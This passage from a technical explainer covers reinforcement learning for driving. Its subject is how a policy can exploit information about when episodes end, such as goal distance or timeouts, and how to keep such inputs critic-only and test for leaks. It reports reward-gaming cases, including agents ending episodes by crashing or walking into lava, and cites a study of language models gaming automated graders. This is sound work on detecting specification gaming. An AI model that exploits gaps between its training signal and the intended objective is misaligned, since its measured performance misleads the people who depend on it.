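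The results suggest the policy was not simply stopping where the human had stopped. In the main evaluation, Charraut and colleagues' best policy travelled 1.69 times as far as the human, on their measure of progress, and ran a red light in 0.09 per cent of scenes. Two rule-based planners also travelled further than the human, about 1.4 times as far.

The same kind of leak is unlikely in Gigaflow because of how it was trained. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained its policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without human recordings. They sampled goals at random across the map and added intermediate waypoints. The policy could not have learned that a path ending at a junction means a red light, because its training paths carried no such information. If the Waymax test supplied the human's lane, as Jaeger and colleagues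 write, this may have made the test easier without affecting what the policy learned.

In that test, Gigaflow's policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another simulated vehicle caused the collision, for example by swerving into the car, or the collision was already under way when the scene began. A helpful lane may have kept the total down, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from these figures.

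Charraut and colleagues' concern also applies to the vanishing cars. Cornelisse and colleagues take each car's goal from its final position in the same recordings, so if the human driver was stopped to give way when the recording ended, the simulated car's goal would be at that spot. The car could reach the goal and disappear without dealing with the traffic the human was waiting for. Their scenes leave out traffic lights, which removes one source of such hints, but others, such as giving way, remain.

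A policy given a recorded human path receives information that exists only because someone has already completed the drive, possibly including where the episode will end. This is closer to observation leakage in the strict sense than the other cases are, but its effect is different. It makes the policy look more competent in simulation than it would be on a road, where there is no recording of the next few seconds. Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Charraut and colleagues describe a policy that used the path to time its risks.

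### Endings that reveal the task

An episode's end can leak information even when it is not an input to the policy. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn without seeing any score and instead earn reward for reaching situations they predict badly. Ordinary training code marks the end of each episode as a termination, using a signal often called "done". Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can leak information about the true reward.

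Their example is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. This reward doesn't depend on bricks, but an agent that maximises it will try to prolong the episode by hitting the ball, which also breaks bricks and produces a high score. An experimenter might then credit the agent's curiosity with a skill it had learned from the way episodes end. With a negative reward at each step, the agent would try to die as quickly as possible, like the car that crashes to avoid further penalties.

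Burda and colleagues therefore had the training algorithm count future reward past the agent's death, treating the return to the start of the game as an ordinary step. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because the start was so familiar that they could predict it well and earned little curiosity reward there. These agents collected more game reward than random agents in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the images, so their success did not depend on the leak.

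Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, tested how much an agent can learn from episode endings alone. Imitation learning trains an agent from an expert's examples instead of a given reward, often by using a second network to score how closely the agent's behaviour matches the expert's. Dsouza removed the expert's examples from that network's training, so it gave a constant negative reward for everything the agent saw. The agent still learned to solve several mazes, because reaching the goal ended the episode and stopped the penalties. An established method that used the examples failed on the same tasks, probably because trying to match the expert interfered with learning from the endings.

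These cases are further from observation leakage than the others, because the signal affects how the training algorithm calculates the return and adds nothing to the policy's observation. They show that the episode boundary alone can teach a policy a complete behaviour that the reward does not describe. However, when Dsouza tried several fixed rewards directly, the agents did not learn as theory would predict, possibly because learning from images is difficult or because of the choice of discount. The method also failed in a maze where stepping into lava ended the episode just as reaching the goal did, so an agent trained only to end the episode had no reason to prefer the goal to the lava.

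## Deciding which inputs the policy and the critic should get

The distance to the goal makes returns easier to predict, but a policy that receives it can learn when risky actions won't be penalized. Giving the distance only to the critic avoids this problem, as long as the extra input doesn't bias the policy's updates. A short proof shows when that condition holds.

### Why a critic-only input leaves the policy's updates unbiased

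Let $h$ be the history, meaning everything the policy has observed and done so far. For a policy without memory, $h$ is just the current observation. Let $i$ be the critic-only signal and $b(h,i)$ the critic's prediction. The training algorithm subtracts $b(h,i)$ from the observed return and multiplies the difference by $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$. A prediction used this way is called a *baseline*.

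The baseline causes no bias if its contribution to the update averages zero. For any particular $h$ and $i$, that average is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\; b(h,i) \;=\; b(h,i) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid h) \;=\; b(h,i)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \;=\; b(h,i)\, \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

The first step uses the identity $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$ and moves $b(h,i)$ outside the sum, since it is the same for every action. The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the network's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

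For example, if a policy brakes with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.3, and a single weight controls the choice, then in the usual parametrisation $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.3 for braking and −0.7 for accelerating. Weighted by their probabilities, these are 0.21 and −0.21, which still cancel when both are multiplied by the critic's baseline prediction. An inaccurate baseline therefore makes the updates noisier but does not change their average.

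The proof's one condition is that, given the history $h$, the signal $i$ must not depend on the action that the critic helps evaluate. The proof weights each action by $\pi(a \mid h)$, which is correct only if knowing $i$ would not change the action's probability.

A scheduled timeout meets this condition. If the simulator will stop the episode at step 1,000, the time left at step 600 is 400 steps, whatever the car does next. The remaining route length also meets it if the simulator measures the length before the car acts. The realised time to the end of the episode, which the training code can only compute afterwards, does not meet it. Suppose the car earns 1 per step, and braking for a cyclist lets the episode run for 14 more steps while accelerating ends it after 3. With a baseline of 8.5, braking has an advantage of +5.5 and accelerating has an advantage of −5.5. A critic that receives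 the realised time predicts both returns exactly, so both advantages are zero and the policy does not learn to brake for the cyclist.

Ebi and colleagues likewise point out that the observed return, when used as a baseline, is not independent of the action. A programming error can have a milder version of this effect. If the data buffer pairs each action with the goal distance recorded one step later, the critic's input reflects how far the action moved the car. The critic's prediction then includes part of the action's effect, and the action gets less credit than it should.

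### What the critic needs besides the extra input

The proof covers only the subtraction. When the algorithm bootstraps, the critic's estimate for the next situation also stands in for rewards not yet collected, and there an error does bias the policy. The estimate then has to be right on average for each history, which mathematically means

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\big[V(h,i)\big]$$

Pinto and colleagues gave their critic only the simulator's state. Baisero and Amato's *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* proves that such a critic generally fails this requirement, while a critic that receives both the history and the state satisfies it. The critic needs the history as well because the state determines how the world will behave, but the policy's actions depend on what it has seen.

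One of their test tasks, Heaven-Hell, illustrates the problem. An agent reaches a fork between a good exit and a bad exit, and it can learn which is which only by visiting a priest first. Suppose the exits give rewards of 1 and −1. At the fork, the agent's expected reward is 1 if it has visited the priest and 0 if it has to guess. The state contains the position of the good exit but no record of the visit. If the agent has visited the priest in half of its arrivals at the fork, a state-only critic predicts 0.5 in both cases. A one-step update then gives the agent no credit for visiting the priest.

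Baisero and Amato show that the value of a state is generally not well defined for a policy with memory. It depends on which histories led to the state, and those histories can have any length, so there is no single probability distribution to average over. In practice, the critic's target keeps changing as the training data change. They add that this need not be catastrophic and probably matters little where the observation shows nearly everything.

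In their experiments it often mattered a great deal. Across eight navigation tasks that required memory, with 20 runs each, the state-only critic was competitive in one, failed completely in four, settled on mediocre behaviour in two and collapsed partway through training in the last. The critic with both history and state matched or beat the alternatives in every task, and it was the only method that learned at all in the two Heaven-Hell tasks.

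A critic that reads the whole history usually needs a memory network of its own. Louette and colleagues prove that it can read the policy's memory instead, as long as it also has the state. The policy chooses its action from its memory, and the state and action determine what happens next, so the state and memory together are enough to predict the future. The critic needs the state because the policy's memory can be the same in two different states.

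In Louette and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, the state-only critic did about as well as the critic with memory in an open arena. When a wall could hide the target, the critic with memory did slightly better. A policy trained with a third critic, which received the state, the latest observation and the previous action, never learned to catch the target. Louette and colleagues attribute this to how little the latest observation reveals about the past. That can't be the whole explanation, because the state-only critic worked well with even less information.

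A critic can benefit from extra information without seeing the full state. The theorem of Ebi and colleagues applies to any signal that the simulator generates from the current state, including the advice of an expert that sees everything. The equation above then holds because averaging $V(h,i)$ over the signals possible after a given history gives $V(h)$. For the car, a designer can therefore give the critic all the policy's inputs plus the goal distance, without the exact position of every other vehicle.

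### How much an extra input helps

An unbiased input may still be useless. Lambrechts and colleagues derive an upper bound on the critic's error, for linear critics and a policy with a fixed kind of memory. When the critic lacks the state, the bound is

$$\text{critic error} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$$

These terms come from limited training, the limits of a linear formula, a mismatch between the situations the algorithm samples and those it bootstraps from, and *aliasing*. The aliasing term, $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$, measures the gap between what the full history reveals about the state and what the policy's memory retains. It disappears when the critic receives the state. For example, suppose a car drives a 20-step route on a road that always looks the same. The full history reveals how many steps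 remain, but a car without memory would have to treat all 20 positions as equally likely.

The bound is more useful for identifying a source of error than for estimating its size. With one-step bootstrapping and a discount of 0.99, the aliasing term is 2,000 if the two sets of beliefs differ by 0.1 at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that another term in their bound for the policy, a residual error in fitting the advantage, may be larger when the critic has the state.

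Aliasing involves information that the policy has lost from its history. A goal distance can also supply information that was never in the history. If routes vary in length, even a complete record of the drive so far won't show how much is left. Ebi and colleagues use a standard inequality for this case: on average, knowing the signal does not increase the return's variance and may greatly reduce it. In the earlier straight-road example, the goal distance reduced the variance from 33.25 to zero.

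Baisero and Amato conjecture instead that the true state helps only as a convenient summary of the history, and that any other state consistent with the history would do as well. The straight road is a counterexample, at least when the algorithm compares the critic's prediction with an observed return. A false but plausible goal distance would make the prediction vary independently of the return, which doubles the variance to 66.5, so the critic would do better with no distance at all.

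#### Testing an input for usefulness

Ebi and colleagues offer two tests of whether a signal is worth including. One needs no trained policy. The engineer collects episodes, for instance with random actions, and fits one model to predict the return from the history and action, and another to predict the signal from the same data. If the two models' errors are related, the signal contains something about the return that the history lacks. To check whether the relation could be due to chance, the engineer shuffles the errors between episodes many times and counts how often the shuffled errors are as strongly related.

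The other test compares two trained critics, one with the signal and one without, to see whether the signal reduces the squared prediction error by more than chance would.

Ebi and colleagues tried both tests on an artificial problem with five state features. The policy saw features 1 and 2, but the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. These are averages over ten runs of the comparison between critics:

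| Features given to the critic | Reduction in prediction error | p-value | Total test return during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −0.014 | 0.80 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 108,000 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.018 | 0.23 | 110,000 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.064 | 0.003 | 123,000 |
| All five | 0.056 | 0.07 | 119,000 |

The right pair of features performed best, slightly ahead of the full state. But an engineer who tested the features one at a time might have discarded feature 5, which looks weak alone but is valuable with feature 4. The returns also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 16,000 to 18,000, so the gain in learning is less certain than the gain in prediction.

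*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Methods*, a set of lecture slides (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2024), advises considering all the information available in training, and one of its examples is a trajectory known in hindsight. The results above complicate this advice. Such a trajectory would easily pass either usefulness test because it contains the consequences of the action, which is also why it fails as a baseline. A designer should therefore check the condition in the proof before running the tests.

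#### The choice in a driving system

In the driving system of Jaeger and colleagues, the critic receives five inputs that the policy does not: the remaining route length, the time until a timeout, the time until the simulator records the car as blocked, and the times until current penalties for nearly colliding and for uncomfortable driving expire.

These inputs had no measurable benefit. The driving score was 42 ± 4 without them and 41 ± 3 with them (± standard deviation over five training runs). With so few runs, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about six points to a gain of about four, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

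Discounting may be part of the reason. With their discount of 0.99 and a steady reward at every step, the return 300 steps from the goal is 95 per cent of what it would be on an endless road. On a route of 1,500 steps, the remaining length therefore makes little difference to the critic's prediction for the first four fifths of the drive. Their algorithm also combines about 20 steps of real reward, on average, before it uses the critic's estimate, which limits the effect of a poor estimate.

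Reserving these inputs for the critic makes sense even if it doesn't raise the score, because they have almost no downside there and each could distort the driving if the policy had it. For example, suppose a penalty will halve the car's reward of 1 per step for ten more steps. Driving on loses about 4.8 in discounted reward. Stopping until the penalty expires delays all the remaining reward by ten steps, which reduces its value by 9.6 per cent. If the goal is fewer than 69 steps away, stopping loses less. A policy that could see the penalty countdown and the goal distance could then get more reward by stopping in traffic for a second, if nothing else penalised stopping.

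### When an input is worth something to the policy

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a precise way to ask what a policy could gain from an input. They draw a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes are facts about the world, a decision and the utility that the decision-maker wants to maximise. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into the decision means that the decision-maker can observe that fact. A fact $X$ has *value of information* if adding such an arrow raises the best achievable expected utility:

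$$\max_{\pi(a \mid o,\,x)} \mathbb{E}[U] \;-\; \max_{\pi(a \mid o)} \mathbb{E}[U] \;>\; 0$$

An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), calls this an observation incentive.

The definition applies to a single decision and to facts that the decision does not affect. In the twenty-step example, it fits a decision at one randomly chosen step, because the car advances at the same rate whichever action it takes. Without the goal distance, a risk gains 0.2 but has a 17 in 20 chance of a penalty of 1, for an expected loss of 0.65, so the best choice is to drive carefully, for a return of 0. With the goal distance, the car can take the risk only in the 3 cases out of 20 where it escapes the penalty, for an average gain of 0.03. Over all 20 steps, the goal distance is worth 0.6. If routes take 19, 20 or 21 steps, a step counter is worth 0.4.

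Everitt and colleagues also prove that a designer can sometimes tell from the graph alone that an observation has no value. This is the case when the graph shows that the observation adds no information about the relevant utility once the decision and the other observations are known. If the graph leaves a connection open, the observation would be valuable for some set of numbers, but perhaps not for the designer's own. Finding out how much an input is worth therefore takes a calculation like the one above.

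Their main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. A predictor that gets the school but not the student's race as input will still respond to race, because the school depends on it. Everitt and colleagues call this a *response incentive*, and it disappears from their example if the predictor doesn't get the school either. Similarly, removing the goal distance from the policy's observation does little good if the observation still includes a proxy for it, such as a step counter.

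The value of information is never negative, because an ideal policy can ignore an input that doesn't help. A calculation based on the training objective will never show that an input should be withheld, so the designer has to repeat it with the intended objective. If the car continues past its goal and every penalty counts, taking a risk loses 0.8 at each of the twenty steps, and knowing the distance to the goal has no value. An input that has value in training but none under the intended objective can only help the policy exploit the difference between the two objectives.

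### A procedure for sorting inputs

Few designers can calculate the best achievable return of a real driving system. Three questions approximate the comparison:

1. Will the input exist in deployment?
2. Does it describe the world or the training episode?
3. Should the right action depend on it?

The policy should get an input only if it will be available in deployment and the right action depends on it. An input that describes the episode is suspect, because the right action rarely depends on when a simulator will stop. The exception is a deadline that also exists in deployment, which Pardo and colleagues rightly recommend showing to the policy. Any input the policy doesn't get can go to the critic if it meets the condition in the proof.

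Here is the result for six inputs to a car that should drive normally all the way to its goal and beyond:

| Input | In deployment? | World or episode? | Should the right action depend on it? | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Yes | World | Yes | Both |
| Ground friction | No | World | Yes | Critic |
| Time until a timeout | No | Episode | No | Critic |
| Remaining route length | Yes | Both | No | Critic |
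| Realised time to the end | No | Episode | No | Neither |
| Goal position | Yes | Both | On the way there, but not on the distance | Critic; policy gets only the route ahead |

The policy can't take ground friction as an input because the car has no sensor for it. But it is good if the policy learns to estimate friction from how the wheels slip, since a good driver does the same. Inferring an input reserved for the critic from the policy's own inputs is harmful only when the right action should not depend on that input.

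Remaining route length is the easiest input to get wrong because it shows when a training episode will end, yet sounds like an ordinary fact about the trip. Any navigation system can display it, so a designer who checks only whether an input will be available on the road will give it to the policy.

#### When the policy needs to know where the goal is

Goal position is harder still, because a car needs some information about where the goal is to reach it. The usual input is a vector from the car to the goal, which contains both direction and distance.

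Some obvious compromises still reveal the distance to the goal when the car is close, where it does harm. Capping the distance at 50 metres hides it for most of the drive but reveals it over the last 50 metres. Giving only the goal's direction works better on a straight road, but if the goal lies 5 metres to one side, its angle from the car's heading still reveals the distance, growing from about 1 degree at 200 metres to 27 degrees at 10 metres.

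A safer input is the route over a constant distance ahead, say the next 50 metres, with every training route continued past its goal. The policy is then shown each turn in time to take it, and the input doesn't reveal how close the goal is. Jaeger and colleagues' policy receives an image covering up to 78 metres ahead, so if the drawn route stopped at the goal, the image would show the remaining distance for the last several seconds of the drive. Their final version draws the route only inside intersections, which makes such a clue much rarer.

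If the car has to park at its goal, the policy needs the distance to the goal as an input. The designer then can't withhold it and has to make sure that the training objective counts what happens after arrival.

A bicycle simulation offers a precedent for leaving out the distance to the goal. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) trained a policy to ride to a goal one kilometre away by turning the handlebars and shifting the rider's weight. The state included the bicycle's tilt and orientation and the handlebar angle. Following Randløv and Alstrøm, who built the simulator, they left out the distance, so the bicycle trained as if it were "infinitely distant" from the goal, but they still rewarded progress towards it.

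They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The policies' median distances ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 kilometres, and the longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 kilometres. (A ride could be shorter than a kilometre because the goal had a radius of 10 metres.) Randløv and Alstrøm's policies had typically ridden about 7 kilometres to reach the same goal.

Both teams left out the distance, so leaving it out can't explain that improvement. Ng and Jordan didn't test a policy that received the distance, and they don't mention safety as a reason for omitting it. Their method searches for a good policy directly, without a critic, so their results can't show what a critic would have gained from the distance. But the rides show that a policy can steer almost straight to a distant goal without receiving the distance as an input.

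## Keeping critic-only inputs out of the policy network

A designer who has sorted the inputs and reserved the goal distance for the critic still has to keep it from reaching the policy. It can get there by five paths:

| Path | How the goal distance affects the action |
|---|---|
| One observation vector | goal distance → vector fed to both networks → policy → action |
| Shared encoder | goal distance → encoder → shared features → policy head → action |
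| Shared memory | goal distance → memory → policy head → action at a later step |
| Privileged teacher | goal distance → teacher → teacher's actions → student that copies them → action |
| Proxy input | step counter or waypoints left → policy → action |

An *encoder* is a group of layers that turns raw inputs into *features*, the internal numbers that later layers use. A *head* is a small network that turns features into one output, such as an action or a value estimate.

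A recurrent memory shared by the policy and the value estimate can also leak the goal distance, one step late. Suppose the code blanks out the distance when it computes an action but includes it when it computes the value estimate, and both computations update the memory. The next action then depends on the previous step's distance. The delay hardly matters, since a car that had four steps left a moment ago has three left now.

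The goal distance can influence the final policy through a teacher, even if that policy never receives it as an input. In the three-stage method that NVIDIA describes, engineers train a teacher with privileged information, train a student to imitate it without that information, and put only the student on the robot. Suppose the teacher takes risks at the last three steps of the twenty-step model, and the student's observation is the same at every step. A student that learns to match the teacher's action probabilities will take the risk with 15 per cent probability at every step. If the trip continues past the goal, the student loses 2.4 on average, as much as the teacher. A student that learns only the teacher's most common action will always drive carefully.

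Roach, the driving policy mentioned earlier for its lane changes, is a teacher of this kind, although it has no goal distance to pass on. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained camera-based students to copy its actions and, in some versions, its value estimates and internal features. Copying a teacher's value estimates could teach a student to infer the goal distance even if the teacher's actions ignore it. Leaving them out may do little harm, since adding them lowered the student's average driving score in five of six comparisons in the training town and did not raise it in the sixth.

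### What a shared encoder learns from the value loss

Suppose the policy and critic share an image encoder, but the goal distance enters only at the value head:

```
image → encoder → features → policy head → action
features + goal distance → value head → value estimate
```

The policy can't read the goal distance, because the network has no path from that input to the action. But training also adjusts the encoder to reduce the value loss, which is the value head's error. If the image contains clues about the remaining distance, the encoder may learn to extract them and pass them to the policy head.

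Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this in Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, the player moves right towards a goal worth 10 points. Two levels began with equivalent scenes that called for the same action, but a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scenes would be worth 7.9 and 6.1. To predict both values, the critic has to tell the levels apart, perhaps by background colour, and in effect memorise how many steps are left in each.

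An agent with a shared encoder, trained on 200 levels, predicted a higher value for the shorter of two levels. Its predictions rose almost linearly during an episode, which suggests that its features encoded the number of steps left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this trend and did better on new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus then separated the policy and value networks and trained the policy network to predict the advantage as well as choose actions. On new levels, this design, DAAC, scored 162 on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, and the best earlier method scored 152. In a test on four games, they kept the separate critic but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage. This variant did worse on new levels, so a separate critic may not be enough if the policy network also has to predict the value.

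They also tried to remove information about the remaining steps directly. An extra network received the features from two moments in an episode and predicted which came first, while the encoder learned to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. This raised the test score only from 162.3 to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6 between runs. None of these experiments tested for risky behaviour near a goal. The results suggest that a value loss can put information about the remaining steps into shared features, but not that a policy will exploit it.

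Separate encoders don't necessarily keep such information out. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared shared and separate encoders in PPO agents on Procgen. With separate encoders, the actor's features contained 20 per cent less information about which level the agent was playing, which agrees with Raileanu and Fergus, but 37 per cent more information about the return still to come. Return and remaining distance are different quantities, though they are closely related when the only reward is at the goal. Garcin and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether value information in the actor's features helps it on new levels.

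In the shared networks of both studies, the value head had no privileged input. Giving it the goal distance might actually reduce the pressure on the encoder. Suppose the return $G$ equals the goal distance $d$, and the value head predicts $V = wz + ud$, where $z$ is the encoder's own estimate of the distance from the image. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial (V-G)^2}{\partial z} = 2(V-G)\,w$$

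Once the value head has learned $u = 1$ and $w = 0$, this gradient is zero and the value loss no longer improves $z$. Earlier in training, before $u$ reaches 1, the loss still improves $z$ to some extent. Without $d$, the value head has to rely on $z$, so the loss keeps improving it. There appears to be no published measurement of this effect in a driving policy.

The policy's own updates can also train an encoder to infer the distance. In the twenty-step model, the risky action is the better choice only in the last three steps, so the policy gets a higher return if it learns features that distinguish those steps. Even a separate policy network can learn them if its permitted inputs contain clues to the distance. DAAC's advantage prediction wouldn't prevent this. Raileanu and Fergus chose the advantage because it should vary less with the number of steps left, but in this model it changes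 sign just before the goal.

Separate networks are still the simplest default, and *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), for example, uses DAAC to avoid overfitting through shared features. The main drawback of separate networks is that the policy network may learn poorly from images without the value loss, as Raileanu and Fergus note from earlier experiments. If the encoder has to be shared, the goal distance should enter only the value head, after the heads split. The engineer can also stop the value loss from changing the encoder, but the encoder then loses the same training signal.

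### Three published layouts

Three driving systems illustrate these choices:

| | Roach (Zhang and colleagues) | CaRL (Jaeger and colleagues) | Tartu self-play (Sisask and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both heads share | Features from image and measurements | Features from image and measurements | Memory or decoder output |
| Critic-only inputs | None | Five numbers | None |
| Explicit count of what is left in the policy's input | No | No | Waypoints left |
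| At the goal or time limit | New target; the drive continues | No more progress reward once the route is complete | Later reward still counts after the time limit |

In Roach, the policy would also receive any number that an engineer added to the measurements to help the critic. The measurements don't include the distance to the target, which would help the critic little because the car keeps driving to a new target when it arrives.

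CaRL keeps most of Roach's layout but gives five numbers only to its critic. The value loss, which has a weight of 0.5 in the training objective, still trains the shared layers unless the code prevents it.

Sisask and colleagues trained two models, one with a recurrent memory feeding both the policy and value heads, and the other with a single decoder output feeding both. The policy therefore receives everything the critic does, including the number of waypoints left. Routes have up to eight waypoints about five seconds apart, so this number roughly indicates the time left on the route. The policy also receives the position of the current waypoint, which on the last leg shows the distance to the end of the route.

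This layout also provides no way to give a useful input to the critic alone. The simulator assigns each car a different tyre friction, which the critic could have used, but no part of the network receives it.

Sisask and colleagues tested whether their Transformer policy used another input, the stop lines at junctions. Hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one of 63 scenarios. They don't report a similar test for the waypoint count, so it is unknown whether the policy uses it.

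### How a current robotics framework separates the inputs

*RSL-RL* (2025) presents a training library for robotics that supports both PPO and teacher–student copying. As RSL-RL's *Configuration* page explains, the simulator returns observations in named groups, and the user assigns groups to each network:

```
obs_groups: {"actor": ["policy"], "critic": ["policy", "privileged"]}
```

The actor and critic are separate models, and they share image encoders only if the user turns that option on.

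The defaults are fairly safe if the user forgets an assignment. According to RSL-RL's *Utils* page, the library looks for a group with the same name as the network, then one called "policy", and raises an error if neither exists. In the example above, omitting the critic's line would remove the critic's privileged inputs without giving them to the actor. The code that connects Isaac Lab, a robot simulation framework, to RSL-RL (*Source code for isaaclab_rl.rsl_rl.rl_cfg*) has no preset assignment, so the user has to write one.

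RSL-RL checks that the named groups exist, but it can't check whether their contents are appropriate. If a programmer puts the goal distance in the "policy" group, both networks in the example receive it. The small library in rl4burn's *Privileged Critic* adds another barrier, because its function for computing actions has no argument for privileged data. But permitted and privileged observations have the same data type, so the code would still compile if a programmer passed the wrong one.

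### Checks before training

Before training starts, an engineer can use a batch of observations and the policy's action outputs to check whether critic-only inputs reach the policy network. The outputs should be the action probabilities or the parameters of the action distribution, because sampled actions vary by chance. The engineer should switch off any random layers for the same reason.

The gradient of each action output with respect to each critic-only input must be zero. The outputs need to be differentiated separately because action probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero even in a network that leaks. A leaking network can also pass this check if its last layer's weights all start at zero, or if the code rounds the input or compares it with a threshold. As a control, the engineer can confirm that the value estimate has a non-zero gradient with respect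 to the goal distance.

One test for leakage replaces the critic-only inputs with random values and checks that the action outputs stay identical. It can catch leaks that pass through rounding or thresholds, but only if the random values cross a point where the output changes. Suppose the distance to the goal is critic-only, but the policy receives a flag that switches on within 5 metres of the goal, on a 1,500-metre route. A random distance has a 1 in 300 chance of switching the flag on, so 100 draws have only a 28 per cent chance of revealing the leak. The test should therefore include extreme values, especially zero. It should also select inputs carefully. The *Observations* page for mjlab, another robotics framework, says that the software joins inputs in the order in which the programmer registered them, so a test that selects an input by its position may change the wrong one after someone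 edits the list.

**Not-a-number values.** This check fills the critic-only inputs with NaN, the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Almost any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, even multiplication by zero. The action outputs must stay finite, while the value estimate should become NaN. The check can find a connection whose weights start at zero, which the other two checks miss, but it gives a false alarm if the code deliberately blocks an input by multiplying it by zero. It would miss the 5-metre flag, because "NaN is less than 5" is false and the flag stays off. By default, RSL-RL raises an error if the simulator's output contains NaN, so the engineer has to insert the NaNs after that error check or turn it off for the test.

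The engineer should change the inputs at the simulator's output, because changing the goal distance after the code has computed the 5-metre flag won't affect the flag. If the policy has a recurrent memory, the engineer has to change the input at one step and compare the actions at later steps.

Even then, all three checks miss proxy inputs such as a step counter, because these are not on the list of critic-only inputs. A student that copies a privileged teacher also passes, since it has no privileged input to change. A check on an untrained network also can't show what a shared encoder will later learn from the value loss. Finding these problems requires tests on the trained policy.

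## Testing a trained policy for a leak

Six tests can help show whether a trained policy acts on the goal distance, including a distance it infers from its permitted inputs. They appear roughly in order from least to most effort, each with the result it would give for a policy that has learned the late risks in the twenty-step model. Probing is last because its results need the most controls, although it takes less computing than retraining.

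| Test | What it requires | Result for the leaking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plot risks against distance to the goal | Logs of ordinary evaluation runs | Risks on the last three steps and nowhere else |
| Change only the suspect input | Recorded observations and the policy network | At step 5, changing the input to two steps left raises the probability of a risk from 0 to 1 |
| Run the simulation past the goal | A change to the simulator | The return falls from +0.6 to −2.4 |
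| Move the goal | New routes in the same scenes | With the goal at step 15, the risks move to steps 13 to 15 |
| Retrain without the input | Several more training runs | The late risks disappear |
| Probe the policy's features | Access to the network's internals | A simple model can read the number of steps left from the features |

An auditor without access to the network can still plot the risks, extend the simulation and move the goal. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a comparable test for language models trained by reinforcement learning. The test detects models that exploit weaknesses in an automatic grader, without using their weights or written reasoning.

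### Plotting risks against distance to the goal

The engineer divides every evaluation route into 50-metre segments, counting back from the goal. The infraction rate at each distance is the number of segments with an infraction divided by the number that a car entered. Dividing by the number of routes would understate the rate near the goal, because some cars crash before they get there. A leak appears as a sharp rise in this rate just before the goal.

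A plot of infractions alone can miss the exploit, because the logs may not include penalties for risks taken late in an episode. The plot should therefore also include risky actions, such as cutting in closely or entering a junction with little time to spare.

Infractions are also rare, so the plot needs a lot of data. Suppose a policy commits infractions in 12 of 400 near-goal segments and in 4 of 400 segments elsewhere. The rates are 3 and 1 per cent, a difference of 2 points. The usual test divides this difference by its standard error, assuming that both kinds of segment share the overall rate of 16 in 800, or 2 per cent:

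$$z = \frac{0.03 - 0.01}{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{400}\right)}} \approx 2.0$$

This z is barely past the conventional threshold of 1.96, which chance exceeds 5 per cent of the time. The formula is only approximate for so few infractions, and by an exact calculation chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time. The same rates in 1,000 segments of each kind would give a z of about 3.2, which chance would produce less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The engineer needs around 770 segments of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

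The engineer should decide which segments count as near the goal before looking at the results. Someone who compares each of twenty segments with the rest of the route and reports the worst will find a z of 2 or more over a third of the time, even if the policy drives the same way everywhere. A real rise in near misses around the goal can also have a cause other than leakage, since goals may often be at junctions or in car parks, where any driver has more near misses. Comparing segments on similar roads removes some of this effect.

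*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends treating a pattern of bad behaviour as a possible loophole and checking whether the reward encourages it. For a leak, this means checking whether training episodes ended at the goal, which may be hard to find out. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and tried to establish the full task description for ten of them, which typically took detailed correspondence with the authors.

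The same logs also show how episodes end, which can reveal an exploit. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent lost 0.1 points for each unit of health lost to hunger or combat, but nothing for walking into lava. It ended 69 per cent of 10,000 evaluation episodes by walking into lava. In 99 per cent of these cases, its food, water or energy was at two or below, so it was close to losing health. An agent trained with a 2-point penalty for dying did not behave this way. The first agent had no clock or memory, but it could tell from its falling supplies when penalties were coming.

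### Changing only the suspect input

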